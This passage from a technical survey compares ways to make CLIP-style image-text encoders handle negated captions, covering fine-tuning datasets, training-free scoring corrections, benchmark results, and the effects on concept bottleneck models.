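Only the third task trains the model to match a negated caption to an image, and it works only if the distractor image lacks the negated thing. Park and colleagues report that CoN-CLIP's distractors came from a search for images similar to the negated captions, and they attribute its weak results to mismatches between those images and captions. If the search used an encoder that ignores "without", it could return streets with billboards for "a city street without billboards", and training on such pairs would teach the model to match that caption to streets with billboards.

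CoN-CLIP was trained on 188,246 of the examples and scored almost 100% on the rest, but its embeddings of negated captions collapsed towards a single point. Two later datasets instead use captions that mention something missing from the image.

### Finding absent objects and checking the image

Alhamoud and colleagues built their training data from CC12M, a collection of about 10 million web images with captions. LLaMA 3.1 first listed the objects that each caption mentions, along with objects that would fit the scene but probably aren't there. An object detector then checked that the first group was present and the second absent. Finally, LLaMA 3.1 wrote natural-sounding captions from the checked lists. This produced two datasets:

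- CC12M-NegCap has three captions per image, about 30 million in total. Each is true and adds an absent object to the original description.
- CC12M-NegMCQ has four captions per image, about 40 million in total. One is true, and the other three are hard negatives that are wrong about what is present or absent.

Park and colleagues made a much smaller set of 229,000 image-caption pairs for their model, NegationCLIP. For 147,000 of them, they used Llama-3-8B to generate an object likely to be in the picture, based on a COCO caption, and LLaVA-1.6 to check the image for it. If the object wasn't there, they used Llama to add its absence to the caption. The other 82,000 pairs came from VQAv2, a collection of questions and answers about photographs. They took questions with the answer "no" and used Llama to work the answer into the caption. These pairs extend the training data from missing objects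 to actions and properties, as in "not swimming".

The check matters because a plausible object is often present even if the caption doesn't mention it. Suppose 30 of 100 suggested objects are in their pictures and the detector misses three of them. If it correctly marks the other 70 as absent, 3 of the 73 negated captions are false, or about 4%. If it misses half of the objects that are present, as it might with small or partly hidden ones, about 18% are false. Many of the concepts in a bottleneck are small parts, so the error rate could be high for the captions that matter most.

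Random objects would make the check easier, since few pictures of kitchens contain a giraffe, but "no giraffe" gives the model little to learn from. Park and colleagues compared the two approaches using only the object captions. With the smallest CLIP model, accuracy on VALSE's existence test was 73.8% after training with random objects and 80.2% with plausible ones. The advantage was only 1.1 to 3.6 percentage points for the other three models. On NegRefCOCOg, one of the larger models got the same result with both. Plausible objects seem worth the extra checking, but the benefit varies by model and test.

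For a list of visual attributes, the question-based captions are probably more relevant. On the CelebA prompt pairs described earlier, NegationCLIP raised average accuracy from 60.8% to 64.0%, while CoN-CLIP scored 60.6%. Park and colleagues note that some attributes, such as "attractive", are subjective, which limits the achievable accuracy. Even so, 64.0% is modest for a choice between two prompts.

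### The loss in NegBench

Alhamoud and colleagues used CLIP's ordinary loss on batches $\mathcal B_{\text{cap}}$ from CC12M-NegCap. For CC12M-NegMCQ, they added a multiple-choice loss. For a batch of $M$ images with four captions each, it is

$$L_{\text{MCQ}} = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\log\frac{e^{\ell_{i,c_i}}}{\sum_{j=1}^{4}e^{\ell_{i,j}}},$$

where $\ell_{i,j}$ is the model's score for image $i$ and its caption $j$, and $c_i$ is the number of the correct caption. The combined loss is

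$$L_{\text{total}} = \alpha\,L_{\text{CLIP}}(\mathcal B_{\text{cap}}) + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{MCQ}}(\mathcal B_{\text{mcq}}).$$

The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. Alhamoud and colleagues also trained CLIP on the original CC12M captions, which shows how much of the improvement comes from further training alone. These are the results for CLIP on COCO:

| Training captions | Recall@5, plain captions | Recall@5, negated captions | Multiple choice |
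|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8% | 48.0% | 39.2% |
| Original CC12M | 58.8% | 54.5% | 34.7% |
| CC12M-NegCap | 58.5% | 57.8% | 47.3% |
| Both negation datasets | 54.2% | 51.9% | 54.4% |

The control run accounts for the entire gain in ordinary recall and for 6.5 of the 9.8 points that fine-tuning on CC12M-NegCap added on negated captions. The new captions therefore helped retrieval less than a comparison with untuned CLIP suggests. As discussed earlier, further training alone can't explain the multiple-choice gain.

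Adding the multiple-choice loss improved the multiple-choice score but worsened retrieval. The model trained on both datasets found fewer images from negated captions than the control did. On video, its recall on negated captions was 43.9%, below the 45.8% of untuned CLIP. One likely reason is that the multiple-choice loss only compares captions for the same image. It doesn't compare how well different images fit the same caption, which is the comparison a bottleneck depends on.

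The model was very sensitive to the multiple-choice loss. With $\alpha = 1$, which leaves this loss out, multiple-choice accuracy was 47.3% and ordinary recall was 58.5%. Giving the loss a weight of 1% raised accuracy to 54.4% and lowered recall to 54.2%. With the multiple-choice loss alone, accuracy reached 59.4%. A designer who wants negated concepts should therefore choose $\alpha$ by how well the encoder ranks images, since an encoder with a high multiple-choice score may rank them worse.

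The gain from fine-tuning also depends on the starting model. NegCLIP's accuracy on the multiple-choice questions rose from 28.6% to 56.2%, which is the 28% gain reported in the NegBench abstract. CLIP gained 15.2 points from the same data.

### Separate losses for false and true negations

Park and colleagues trained NegationCLIP on negated captions with CLIP's ordinary loss, and the smallest model's accuracy on VALSE rose from 71.0% to 80.2%. Training that model on the original captions of the same images instead lowered its accuracy from 71.0% to 68.4%. For the three larger models, however, training on the original captions alone produced between 41% and 63% of the gain on this test. The comparison with original captions is therefore necessary for each model.

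Xu designed Omni-NegCLIP around the difference between negating something visible and negating something absent. The presence-based objective uses an image $I$, its true caption $C$ and a false negated caption $C'$ from CC-Neg. One part of it compares the two captions directly:

$$-\log\frac{e^{s(I,C)}}{e^{s(I,C)}+e^{s(I,C')}},$$

where $s$ is the cosine multiplied by CLIP's learned scale. Two other parts match images and captions across the batch, with the false negated captions as additional wrong answers for each image.

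The absence-based objective uses negated captions that are true. It matches each image to its original caption and, separately, to its negated one. It also pushes the two captions apart with the penalty

$$\max\big(0,\;s(C,C')+m\big),$$

which disappears only when their similarity is below $-m$. Each objective averages its three parts, and the total loss is the sum of the two objectives.

When Xu removed the part of training that matches images to true negated captions, accuracy on NegRefCOCOg fell from 64.6% to 54.8%, below untuned CLIP's 57.7%. Accuracy on CC-Neg stayed above 99%. This supports the earlier point that a model trained only on false negated captions can learn to avoid all negated captions, including true ones.

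The penalty also pushes apart captions that can both be true of the same photograph, such as "a kitchen" and "a kitchen with no fridge". Xu set $m$ to 0.9. With the learned scale, as in Xu's formula, the two caption vectors must be close to a right angle to avoid the penalty. If $s$ were a plain cosine, they would have to point in nearly opposite directions, and no image could then score above 0.22 with both. Either way, the penalty can move the vector for the affirmative caption as well as the negated one.

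Without the penalty, accuracy on NegRefCOCOg was 61.8%, so the penalty seems to help. But Xu chose the final model's $m$ by comparing ten values on this same benchmark, which has only 440 comparisons, so the 64.6% may be slightly too high.

### HANCLIP and hyperbolic distance

Le and colleagues tried to use less data. They trained HANCLIP on 20,000 examples from CC-Neg, each with an image, its caption $P$, a false negated caption $N$ and a third caption $P'$. They made $P'$ by putting $P$ into one of 26 templates, such as "It is not false that ...", so that it contains a negation but means the same as $P$.

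One part of the loss replaces the cosine with a distance in hyperbolic space, a curved space in which distances grow rapidly towards the edge. This makes room for tree-like hierarchies, with general ideas near the centre and specific ones further out. For points $x$ and $y$, the distance is

$$D(x,y)=\frac{2}{\sqrt c}\tanh^{-1}\!\left(\sqrt c\,\lVert -x\oplus_c y\rVert\right),$$

where $c$ controls the curvature and $\oplus_c$ is the version of addition that fits this space. The loss brings $P'$ closer to the image and to $P$, and treats $N$ as a wrong answer. If the vectors have length 1 before they enter this space, as CLIP's do for scoring, all of them end up equally far from the centre. The distance then depends only on the angle between two vectors, and the room for hierarchies goes unused.

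The other part of the loss concerns the angles between the three captions. Seen from $N$, the captions $P$ and $P'$ should lie in similar directions. Seen from $P'$, the captions $P$ and $N$ should lie in different ones:

$$L_{\text{angle}} = \big[1-\cos(\overrightarrow{NP},\overrightarrow{NP'})\big]+\cos(\overrightarrow{P'N},\overrightarrow{P'P}).$$

With a larger CLIP model, the hyperbolic loss alone lowered NegBench's multiple-choice accuracy from 38.0% to 37.2%, and adding the angular loss raised it to 40.1%. Le and colleagues didn't report the angular loss by itself or the same contrastive loss with ordinary cosines, so their results don't show that hyperbolic geometry helps with negation.

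They did report accuracy by type of question, including for a CLIP model that had already been trained on NegBench's data. The figures are for the smallest architecture:

| Model | Affirmative | Negated | Hybrid | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 69.2% | 6.9% | 39.5% | 39.4% |
| CLIP with HANCLIP training | 62.4% | 10.9% | 43.4% | 39.6% |
| CLIP trained on NegBench's data | 73.0% | 34.1% | 56.4% | 55.0% |
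| The same with HANCLIP training | 81.5% | 31.3% | 60.6% | 58.5% |

HANCLIP training hardly changed CLIP's average score. It raised the score on negated questions by 4.0 points but lowered the score on affirmative ones by 6.8. Le and colleagues suggest that hybrid questions are easier because they name something visible, which pure negations don't. Another possible explanation lies in their training captions. The templates turn a negation back into an affirmation, and the plainly negated captions are always false for their image, so the model gets no examples in which "no X" correctly describes a picture.

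### Ignoring an object and rejecting it

After training on millions of true negated captions, CLIP still answers only about a third of the purely negated questions correctly, well below its averages of 54% or 55%. Purely negated questions are the type closest to a concept such as "no rosy breast".

The recall figures are also ambiguous. Adding a negation to the caption lowered recall@5 by 6.8 points for untuned CLIP, 4.3 points for the control and 0.7 points after training on CC12M-NegCap. The drop would be small if the encoder handled "no fork" correctly, but it would also be small if the encoder had learned to leave the whole phrase out of the text vector, so that retrieval relied on the rest of the caption.

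Kim and colleagues call this dilution, as opposed to rejection, and argue that fine-tuning can't achieve more. In their account, an image contains each visual concept to a degree that is never negative, so even with perfect training data and unlimited capacity, fine-tuning would only drive the text's weight on the negated concept to zero. The presence of forks would then no longer raise an image's score for a caption that says there are none, but it wouldn't lower the score either.

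Dilution is much better than affirmation bias for a long caption, but it leaves almost nothing to score in a short bottleneck concept. If the encoder removes "red head" from "no red head", the remaining vector can't rank birds by whether they have a red head, and its AUC will be close to 0.5.

The limit that Kim and colleagues describe is more plausible as a claim about what training tends to produce. It can't be a general limit on which vectors exist, because the reverse of a good "dog" vector ranks dog-free images first. Testing the fine-tuned encoders on COCO-Confusion, where all the images match the rest of the query, would help settle whether the encoders reject negated objects or only ignore them.

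### Which layers to train

Most of these methods, including CoN-CLIP, NegationCLIP and Omni-NegCLIP, train only the text encoder, so a photograph keeps its original vector. Park and colleagues trained only the text encoder so that it could replace CLIP's in other systems without further training.

In each run, Xu trained only one of the text encoder's twelve layers, together with the final projection into the shared space. Training an early layer worked better than training a later one for both kinds of negation. Xu suggests that early layers are better at sentence structure, which the model needs to work out what "no" applies to. This fits the tracing by Quantmeyer and colleagues, in which the effect of "no" began to move to other positions at layer 4.

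Omni-NegCLIP therefore trains only the first six layers and the projection. It scored 64.6% on NegRefCOCOg, compared with 63.2% when Xu trained all twelve layers. The difference is six comparisons out of 440, which is too few to show that training fewer layers is better, but the result suggests that training the later layers is unnecessary.

HANCLIP changes both encoders through small low-rank adjustments to their attention layers. Alhamoud and colleagues don't specify which layers they trained, so anyone using one of their models should check whether it still gives a few test images the same vectors as the original CLIP.

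### What a bottleneck can gain

If the image encoder stays the same, fine-tuning can't add visual evidence. A new text vector can only make better or worse use of what the image vectors already contain. This could still improve an affirmative concept such as "long pointed beak", because the new vector might capture information about beaks in the image vectors that the old one didn't.

Affirmative vectors do change in practice. The smallest NegationCLIP model classified 61.0% of ImageNet correctly, compared with 62.0% for CLIP, and CoN-CLIP improved accuracy on CIFAR-100 by up to 10.95%. The image encoders were unchanged, so these differences must come from new vectors for ordinary class names. Average accuracy can also hide large changes in single concepts. Switching to the fine-tuned encoder may therefore improve or worsen a bottleneck even if all its concepts are affirmative.

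None of the work on these five models includes a test in a concept bottleneck, and such tests appear to be rare or nonexistent. The closest evidence comes from CLIPSeg, a system that marks the part of an image described by a phrase. Park and colleagues replaced its text encoder and left everything else unchanged. They measured the overlap between the marked region and the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1.

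| Text encoder in CLIPSeg | Phrases without negation | Phrases with negation |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 0.562 | 0.267 |
| CoN-CLIP | 0.539 | 0.123 |
| NegationCLIP | 0.561 | 0.288 |

NegationCLIP helped a little with negated phrases and did almost no harm to other phrases. CoN-CLIP cut the overlap on negated phrases by more than half, even though its training also left the image encoder unchanged. A new text encoder can therefore be an unsafe replacement even when the image vectors stay the same.

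Park and colleagues found a similar pattern in Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. With the original encoder, 29.5% of images for negated prompts showed the subject and left out the excluded feature, according to a model that answered questions about the images. NegationCLIP raised this to 44.9%, while CoN-CLIP lowered it to 24.3%. Replacing both text encoders in the larger SDXL raised the figure from 30.8% to 42.1% but lowered a general measure of how well images match their prompts from 0.849 to 0.802.

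### A checklist for swapping the encoder

A finished Label-free CBM no longer uses CLIP, because its concept layer has already learned to reproduce CLIP's scores. Replacing CLIP's encoder with the fine-tuned one therefore has no effect until someone retrains that layer. If a bottleneck instead computes CLIP scores for each new image, the replacement changes those scores immediately, and the bottleneck's old settings may not fit the new scores.

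Suppose "a tail" had a mean score of 0.22 and a standard deviation of 0.02, and the new encoder lowers every score by 0.01. If the bottleneck still subtracts the old mean, every standardised activation falls by 0.5. If the scores are normally distributed, the share of images labelled "NOT a tail" rises from 50% to 69%, even though the order of the images does not change.

The following steps are inferred from how these bottlenecks work:

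1. Check whether the image vectors have changed. If they have, as with HANCLIP, recompute them for all images.
2. Encode every concept again and recompute the full table of concept scores.
3. Run the filters again and reconsider their cut-offs. Label-free CBM deletes a bird concept if its five highest scores average below 0.26, a value chosen for the original CLIP. After a general drop of 0.01, a concept at 0.265 would disappear from the list even though the images are the same. The filters for duplicates and class names also depend partly on the text encoder.
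4. Retrain the concept layer if the bottleneck has one, and recompute the mean and standard deviation of each activation.
5. Retrain the final layer. Its old weights belong to the old scores, and a concept may now have a different relation to the classes.
6. Choose new thresholds for presence and absence on labelled images that are not part of the final test.
7. Repeat the within-class test for every affirmative concept used to claim absence, including those that passed with the old encoder. For negated concepts, also check that the prompt reverses the ranking.
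8. Compare the result with an encoder trained on the original captions of the same images, if one is available. Otherwise, an improvement from additional training could look like an improvement in negation.

The first comparison should use the old concept list, without applying the filters again. If the new encoder also changes which concepts pass the filters, a difference in accuracy could come from the list instead of the scores. Once the effect on the scores is clear, the designer can apply the filters and retrain the final version.

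## Handling negation without retraining the encoder

A new text encoder changes the vector of every concept, including those that worked before. Several methods avoid this by keeping CLIP's weights fixed and changing only how they score texts that contain a negation. They first identify the negated concept. For "a kitchen with no fridge", they estimate how well the image matches "a fridge" and lower the image's score if the match is good. In the formulas below, $Q$ is the full text, $A$ is the affirmative part, and $N$ is the negated concept written without the negation.

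### Correcting the text vector

Aggarwal, More and colleagues, in *Seeing what’s not there* (2026), start from the observation that CLIP's text vectors can be added. The sum of the vectors for "cat" and "flower" lies close to the vector for "cat and flower". Plain subtraction works less well because the vectors of different concepts overlap, so they subtract only the part of the caption's vector that points along the denied concept. Kim and colleagues write this rule as

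$$\tilde q \propto q-\lambda\,\langle q,n\rangle\,n,$$

where $q$ and $n$ are the vectors of $Q$ and $N$, and $\lambda$ sets how much to remove. Aggarwal and colleagues also add an anchor, the vector of an uninformative text, to bring the result back to where CLIP's text vectors normally lie.

Without the anchor, the corrected vector's similarity to $N$ is proportional to $(1-\lambda)\langle q,n\rangle$. At $\lambda=1$ this is zero, which is the dilution described earlier. Above 1 it is negative, so matching $N$ lowers an image's score. Kim and colleagues argue that correcting the text vector can't make this similarity negative, yet their reimplementation of this method uses $\lambda=1.9$. For their largest encoder, they report identical results for this version and for a plain projection with $\lambda=1$, so it is unclear which value of $\lambda$ produced them.

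One test by Aggarwal and colleagues suggests that the correction may only dilute the effect of a denied object, not reverse it. They gave CLIP ten captions for each CIFAR-10 image, each denying a different one of the ten classes. Ordinary CLIP picked the caption that denied the visible object for about 90% of the images. With the correction, this fell to 10.2%, which they take as a sign of good understanding because it matches random guessing. But a model that understood the captions would pick the single false one close to 0% of the time. A rate of 10% would be expected if the correction had removed the object from the vector without reversing its effect.

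Kazemi Ranjbar, Alhamoud and Ghassemi (2025), in *SpaceVLM*, treat "A but not N" as a region of the embedding space. A language model splits the caption into $A$ and $N$. Around each text vector they draw a spherical cap, the set of vectors whose cosine with it is at least $t$. The target region lies inside the cap of $A$ and outside the cap of $N$, and they score images with one vector in the middle of it:

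$$d=\frac{\sin(\alpha+\theta/2)}{\sin\theta}\,a-\frac{\sin(\alpha-\theta/2)}{\sin\theta}\,n.$$

Here $a$ and $n$ are the two text vectors, $\theta$ is the angle between them and $\alpha=\arccos t$. The paper's equation has a plus sign before the second term, but its pseudocode has a minus sign, which the geometry supports. If $n$ lies at 0° on a circle and $a$ at $\theta$, the part of $A$'s cap outside $N$'s cap runs from $\alpha$ to $\theta+\alpha$. Its midpoint is at $\alpha+\theta/2$, the direction given by the minus sign.

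The threshold $t$ only sets the weights on the two texts. Nothing in the method compares the image's own similarity to $N$ with $t$. The recommended values, 0.90 to 0.95, would be far too high for that, since CLIP's image-text cosines are usually much lower. The weights at $t=0.90$ depend on how similar the two texts are:

| Cosine between $A$ and $N$ | Weight on $A$ | Weight on $N$ |
|---|---|---|
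| 0.9 | 1.44 | −0.51 |
| 0.8 | 1.16 | −0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.99 | +0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.94 | +0.14 |

In the last two rows the caps don't overlap, and the weight on $N$ becomes positive, so an image scores higher for showing the denied concept. This happens whenever the cosine between the texts is below $2t^2-1$, which is 0.62 at $t=0.90$ and about 0.81 at $t=0.95$. Anyone who uses the formula should check each pair of texts and use $A$ alone if the caps don't overlap.

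Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues justify the region with a proof sketch that no single vector can separate images without cats from images with cats, though their method still ends with a single vector. They show that some images without cats must score about zero or lower. They treat this as a contradiction, but it isn't one, because cosines can be negative. A single vector would still separate the two groups if every image without a cat scored at least −0.20 and every image with one scored at most −0.25.

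Sammani and colleagues instead steer the text encoder's internal states along a learned negation direction, which raised the share of correct top results on their short queries from 44.9% to 54.3%.

### Adding a penalty that depends on the image

Know-Thy-Not, the method by Kim and colleagues, combines a corrected text vector with a separate penalty for the denied concept:

$$s=S(I,\tilde q)-w\Big[\sigma\big(\kappa\,(S(I,N)-\tau)\big)-\tfrac12\,\sigma\big(\kappa\,(S(I,A)-\tau)\big)\Big].$$

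The logistic function $\sigma$ acts as a soft threshold, and $\kappa=50$ makes it fairly steep. Some images have high similarity to almost every text, so Kim and colleagues don't use a fixed threshold. They set $\tau$ to the same image's average score on the concepts that the text affirms.

If the text affirms only one concept, $\tau$ is $S(I,A)$. The second term is then always one quarter, and the penalty depends on whether $N$ matches the image better than $A$ does. For the text "a car but no traffic light" and an image that scores 0.25 for the car, the first term is 0.08 if the traffic light scores 0.20, 0.50 if it scores 0.25 and 0.92 if it scores 0.30. A small traffic light behind a large car may therefore lead to only a small penalty. If the text affirms nothing, as in "no red head", $\tau$ is undefined and a designer would have to choose a reference.

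The weight $w$ is one divided by the square root of the number of candidates, which gives 0.5 for four captions and 0.014 for 5,000 images. At its steepest point, the penalty changes the total by 6.25 times the change in $S(I,N)$ in the four-caption multiple-choice question, but by only 0.18 times that change in the 5,000-image search. A bottleneck has no natural number of candidates, so using the penalty there would also require another way to choose $w$.

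CLIPGlasses, the method in *Not Just What's There*, trains two small modules on top of the frozen encoders. One, called Lens, estimates the vector of the denied concept from the early and final layers of the text encoder. Its training target is CLIP's own vector for a sentence such as "This image shows a dog". The other, Frame, uses the image and the text to predict a strength $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Up to a common scale, the score is

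$$s=S(I,Q)-m\,\lambda\,\max\big(S(I,\hat n),\,0\big),$$

where $\hat n$ is the vector from Lens. A small classifier sets $m$ to 1 if the text seems to contain a negation and to 0 otherwise.

CLIPGlasses's correction can only lower the score of a negated text. That is all CC-Neg requires, so its 96.6% on that benchmark is weak evidence that it can recognise when "no dog" correctly describes an image.

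The limit on $\lambda$ also matters. Suppose the encoder lowers every score by a fixed $d$ when it reads "no", Lens recovers the vector for "a red head" perfectly, and $\lambda$ is the same for every image. The score for "no red head" is then

$$(1-\lambda)\,S(I,\text{"a red head"})-d.$$

Because $\lambda$ is below 1, the birds with red heads still rank first. The order can reverse only if Frame gives them a higher strength than the others, so the method depends heavily on what that module has learned.

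### Measuring presence and reversing it

Pokhrel and colleagues call their method Negation-Aware Evidence Scoring (NAES). A text model with about two million parameters, NegSplit, finds the negated phrase and deletes it. For "a kitchen with no toaster", NAES first scores "a kitchen" and then adds

$$0.3\,\big[c-S(I,N)\big]\;\sigma\!\left(\frac{S(I,A)-\mu}{v}\right).$$

The correction is negative if the toaster's score is above the reference $c$ and positive if it is below. The last factor makes the correction small for images that don't match "a kitchen". In that factor, $\mu$ and $v$ are the mean and standard deviation of the affirmative scores.

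If nothing remains after the deletion, as with "no toaster", NAES reflects the evidence for a toaster around a reference $c'$:

$$R=2c'-E(I,N).$$

The evidence $E$ comes from the whole image and 13 smaller crops. For each crop, NAES subtracts the median response to the 80 object categories in COCO, then keeps the strongest result. A small object can therefore count even if it hardly affects the whole image's vector. Encoding the crops is the main reason a multiple-choice question takes about 4.6 times as long as with CLIP.

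Pokhrel and colleagues estimated both references from web images in which an object detector had marked objects as present or absent. The value of $c$ is the whole-image score at which a fitted logistic model assigns equal probability to presence and absence, about 0.215 for OpenAI's CLIP and 0.147 for a CLIP trained on LAION-2B. Using 20,000 images instead of 300,000 would have given 0.234 for OpenAI's CLIP. They use one reference for all objects, although a visible fork and a visible giraffe may have very different typical scores.

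For multiple-choice questions, a second version of NAES replaces the external reference with the average evidence for all objects mentioned in the four captions. "No chair" raises a caption's score if the evidence for a chair is below that average. A search engine or a bottleneck with a single prompt wouldn't have the alternative captions this version needs.

### Results on the same benchmarks

All the encoders in this table use the smallest common architecture, ViT-B/32. The figures come from tables by Kazemi Ranjbar, Kim, Pokhrel and their colleagues. These groups rely partly on each other's published results, so small differences between methods mean little.

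| Training data of the encoder | Method | Multiple choice, COCO | Multiple choice, VOC2007 | Recall@5, negated COCO captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None | 39.2% | 37.9% | 47.9% |
| OpenAI | SpaceVLM | 66.3% | 81.1% | 55.1% |
| OpenAI | Embedding correction | 72.5% | 78.6% | not given |
| OpenAI | NAES, external reference | 70.3% | 81.0% | 56.4% |
| OpenAI | NAES, using the other captions | 78.7% | 91.5% | not applicable |
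| LAION-2B | None | 24.4% | 27.2% | 57.9% |
| LAION-2B | Embedding correction | 70.0% | 75.5% | 58.3% |
| LAION-2B | Know-Thy-Not | 79.5% | 92.1% | 62.0% |
| LAION-2B | NAES, external reference | 74.6% | 81.4% | 64.7% |
| LAION-2B | NAES, using the other captions | 82.4% | 93.0% | not applicable |

Aggarwal and colleagues' embedding correction method also helps encoders that have already learned from negated captions. According to *Seeing What's Not There*, it raised a fine-tuned NegCLIP from 54.0% to 66.2% on the multiple-choice questions. Newer encoders benefit too. With Know-Thy-Not, SigLIP2 So400m rose from 23.9% to 81.0% on COCO.

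These gains are much larger than those from fine-tuning, especially on purely negated answers, where Kazemi Ranjbar and colleagues raised CLIP's accuracy on COCO from 6.6% to 71.8%. They tuned $t$ on validation data for each dataset and trained their caption splitter on small subsets of NegBench, which may have helped.

In tests by Pokhrel and colleagues, the NAES version that uses the other captions answered 84.5% of the purely negated COCO questions correctly. As a control, they took the evidence about the denied objects from an unrelated image, and this version still answered 48.6% correctly. The baseline for the 84.5% is therefore about 49%, not the 25% expected from guessing among four captions.

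More than half of the retrieval gain came from ignoring the denied object. Ordinary CLIP ranked the correct image first for 25.0% of the negated captions. Deleting the negated phrase raised this to 29.4%, and combining two prompt templates raised it to 31.7%. Only the last step, to 33.3%, came from counting the denied object against the image.

COCO-Confusion is a better test of whether a method rejects the denied object. On the two-object queries with the LAION-2B encoder, Kim and colleagues report a mean average precision of 63.2% for CLIP, 73.2% for embedding correction and 82.8% for Know-Thy-Not. They say 20–50% of the images contain the denied object, so a random order would score roughly 50–80%, depending on the collection. Only Know-Thy-Not scores above that range. Two fine-tuned encoders, CLIP trained on NegBench's data and NegationCLIP, scored 68.8% and 72.9%. These results don't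 show that fine-tuning taught the encoders to reject the denied object, because they may only have stopped favouring it.

CLIPGlasses does much worse on the COCO multiple-choice questions. *Not Just What's There* reports that it scores 34.5% or 35.9%, depending on the training data, compared with 25.7% for CoN-CLIP. Both CLIPGlasses scores are below the 39.2% for ordinary CLIP in the table. However, *Not Just What's There* gives no result for ordinary CLIP on this test, and it reports 10.2% for NegCLIP where the SpaceVLM paper reports 26.8%, so the set-ups may differ.

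These methods have a clear advantage over fine-tuning on affirmative queries. SpaceVLM and NAES don't change the score of a text without a negation, so recall on ordinary captions stays exactly the same. Know-Thy-Not changed this recall by at most 0.1 percentage points. After training on CC-Neg, CLIPGlasses lowered ImageNet accuracy from 53.9% to 53.3%, while CoN-CLIP lowered it to 51.0%. A bottleneck whose concepts are all affirmative can therefore adopt SpaceVLM or NAES without a new audit, but it wouldn't benefit from either method.

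False captions that correctly name one visible object but deny another remain difficult. When Pokhrel and colleagues replaced one wrong option with such a caption, accuracy on COCO fell from 78.7% to 60.0% with the version that uses the other captions, and from 70.3% to 60.2% with the external reference. A good match with the named object can outweigh the evidence that the denied one is present.

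### What the parser misses

A scoring rule works only if the method finds the denied concept. Kim and colleagues use spaCy, a standard language-processing library, to look for cues such as "no", "without", "missing" and "free of". "A kitchen whose fridge has been removed" contains no such cue, so the parser would treat the text as affirmative, and CLIP would probably prefer kitchens with fridges. Implicit negations that the encoder has learned as ordinary descriptions, such as "a bald man", need no parser.

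Aggarwal and colleagues report that their rule-based parser has trouble with implicit negation and with complicated sentences, such as one about a table that is "clearly not present". They suggest replacing it with a small language model, and point out that the benchmarks lack implicit negations. The benchmark scores therefore don't measure how well the methods handle them.

Even when negation is explicit, it is hard to identify exactly which words are negated. On 400 human-annotated captions, NegSplit classified the structure correctly 95% of the time, but its phrase for the negated content exactly matched the human one only 46% of the time. Pokhrel and colleagues found that these mismatches had no clear effect on retrieval, probably because deleting roughly the right words is enough for that task. Mismatches could matter more when the phrase's score is subtracted.

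The kind of negation also affects accuracy. For a description such as "a silver refrigerator that is not open", Pokhrel and colleagues subtracted the score for an open silver refrigerator from the score for a silver one. This was correct for 44.8% of the 58 descriptions in NegRefCOCOg that negate an attribute or state, compared with 56.9% for CLIP. The sample is small, but it gives no reason to expect subtraction to help with colours and patterns. CLIPGlasses is similarly limited on negations that aren't visual, such as "not authentic".

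The parser is the easiest part to replace for a concept bottleneck, because the concept list is short and fixed and a person can write $A$ and $N$ for every negated concept.

### Subtraction as a negative weight

Suppose a designer adds the concept "a red head but no rosy breast" to a linear bottleneck and scores it as

$$S(I,A)-0.5\,S(I,N),$$

with "a red head" as $A$ and "a rosy breast" as $N$. If the final layer gives this concept a weight of 4, its contribution is $4\,S(I,A)-2\,S(I,N)$. A bottleneck that contains only the two affirmative concepts, with weights of 4 and −2, makes exactly the same contribution. Some invented scores show what this means for four woodpeckers:

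| Photograph | "a red head" | "a rosy breast" | Combined concept | Contribution either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White breast, plainly visible | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Rosy breast, plainly visible | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Rosy breast, very small in the picture | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.72 |
| Breast hidden behind the trunk | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.76 |

The combined concept treats the small rosy breast the same as the white one, and the bird with the hidden breast gets the highest score. The subtraction adds no information about breasts. It relies on the assumption that a low score for "a rosy breast" shows absence, which is what the auditor needed to check.

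If a pure negation such as "no rosy breast" gets the score $k-S(I,N)$ with any constant $k$, standardising removes the constant and leaves $-z$, where $z$ is the standardised score for "a rosy breast". In Label-free CBM, the cube in the training objective preserves signs, so the concept layer would learn the same sign reversal. A high value for "no rosy breast" and the display "NOT a rosy breast" would then be two ways of describing the same number.

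The equivalence applies to what the bottleneck can compute. Training may still produce a final layer that uses different concepts, because the sparsity penalty is smaller for one weight on a combined concept than for two separate weights. That could shorten an explanation, but it does not make the claim of absence more reliable.

### Which methods add more than subtraction

SpaceVLM only contributes a choice of weights. Both weights are constants for a given pair of texts, so a linear layer with $A$ and $N$ as inputs can reproduce the score. Embedding correction is also linear in the image vector. It subtracts a fixed multiple of $S(I,N)$, though reproducing it exactly would require the scores of the original text and the anchor as further inputs.

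Know-Thy-Not uses a threshold, which a linear layer can't reproduce. Comparing $N$ with $A$ in the same image could help if something raises both scores equally, as a close-up might. But when $N$ scores low, the penalty is small whether the part is absent, hidden or too small for CLIP to detect. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the opposite error also occurs, with $N$ scoring high when it is absent, and say that their threshold reduces such cases but doesn't eliminate them.

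The learned subtraction strength in CLIPGlasses depends on the image as well as the text, so Frame could in principle learn to subtract less when the score for $N$ is unreliable. But its training does little to encourage this, because it learns from matching images and captions, with no labels that separate hidden parts from absent ones.

The crops in NAES are the most useful addition for a bottleneck because they supply visual evidence that the whole-image vector may lack, but the reference level in NAES disappears when a bottleneck standardises a purely negated concept. The crop evidence covers only COCO's 80 object categories, which include "bird" but not beaks or breasts, so a designer would have to extend it. Pokhrel and colleagues state that weak evidence of presence does not prove absence in either version of their score, because the object may be hidden or the model may have missed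 it.

None of this replaces the within-class test of low scores, since a reversed score separates the two groups no better than the original did.

The methods are more useful for searching an archive, where no one trains a final layer that could learn a negative weight. An auditor might use one to find photographs of woodpeckers without a visible beak, but shouldn't build the test set from the results. The search would return photographs with low scores for "beak" and leave out those that score high despite showing no beak, so the test would make low scores look like better evidence of absence than they are.

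## Deciding absence with detectors, questions or a few labels

To decide whether a woodpecker lacks a rosy breast, an object detector can search the photograph for one, a multimodal language model can answer a question about the photograph, or a person can look at it. A bottleneck can learn its concepts from any of these decisions instead of CLIP's scores.

Dropping CLIP doesn't solve the problem by itself. The CLIP-free bottleneck by Sammani and colleagues maps an ordinary classifier's image features into the space of a text encoder, using only class names for training. Its concept activations are still cosine similarities. A photograph of a goldfish should be mapped close to the word "goldfish", and therefore close to related words such as "fins", whether or not the fins are visible.

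### Detectors that accept any phrase

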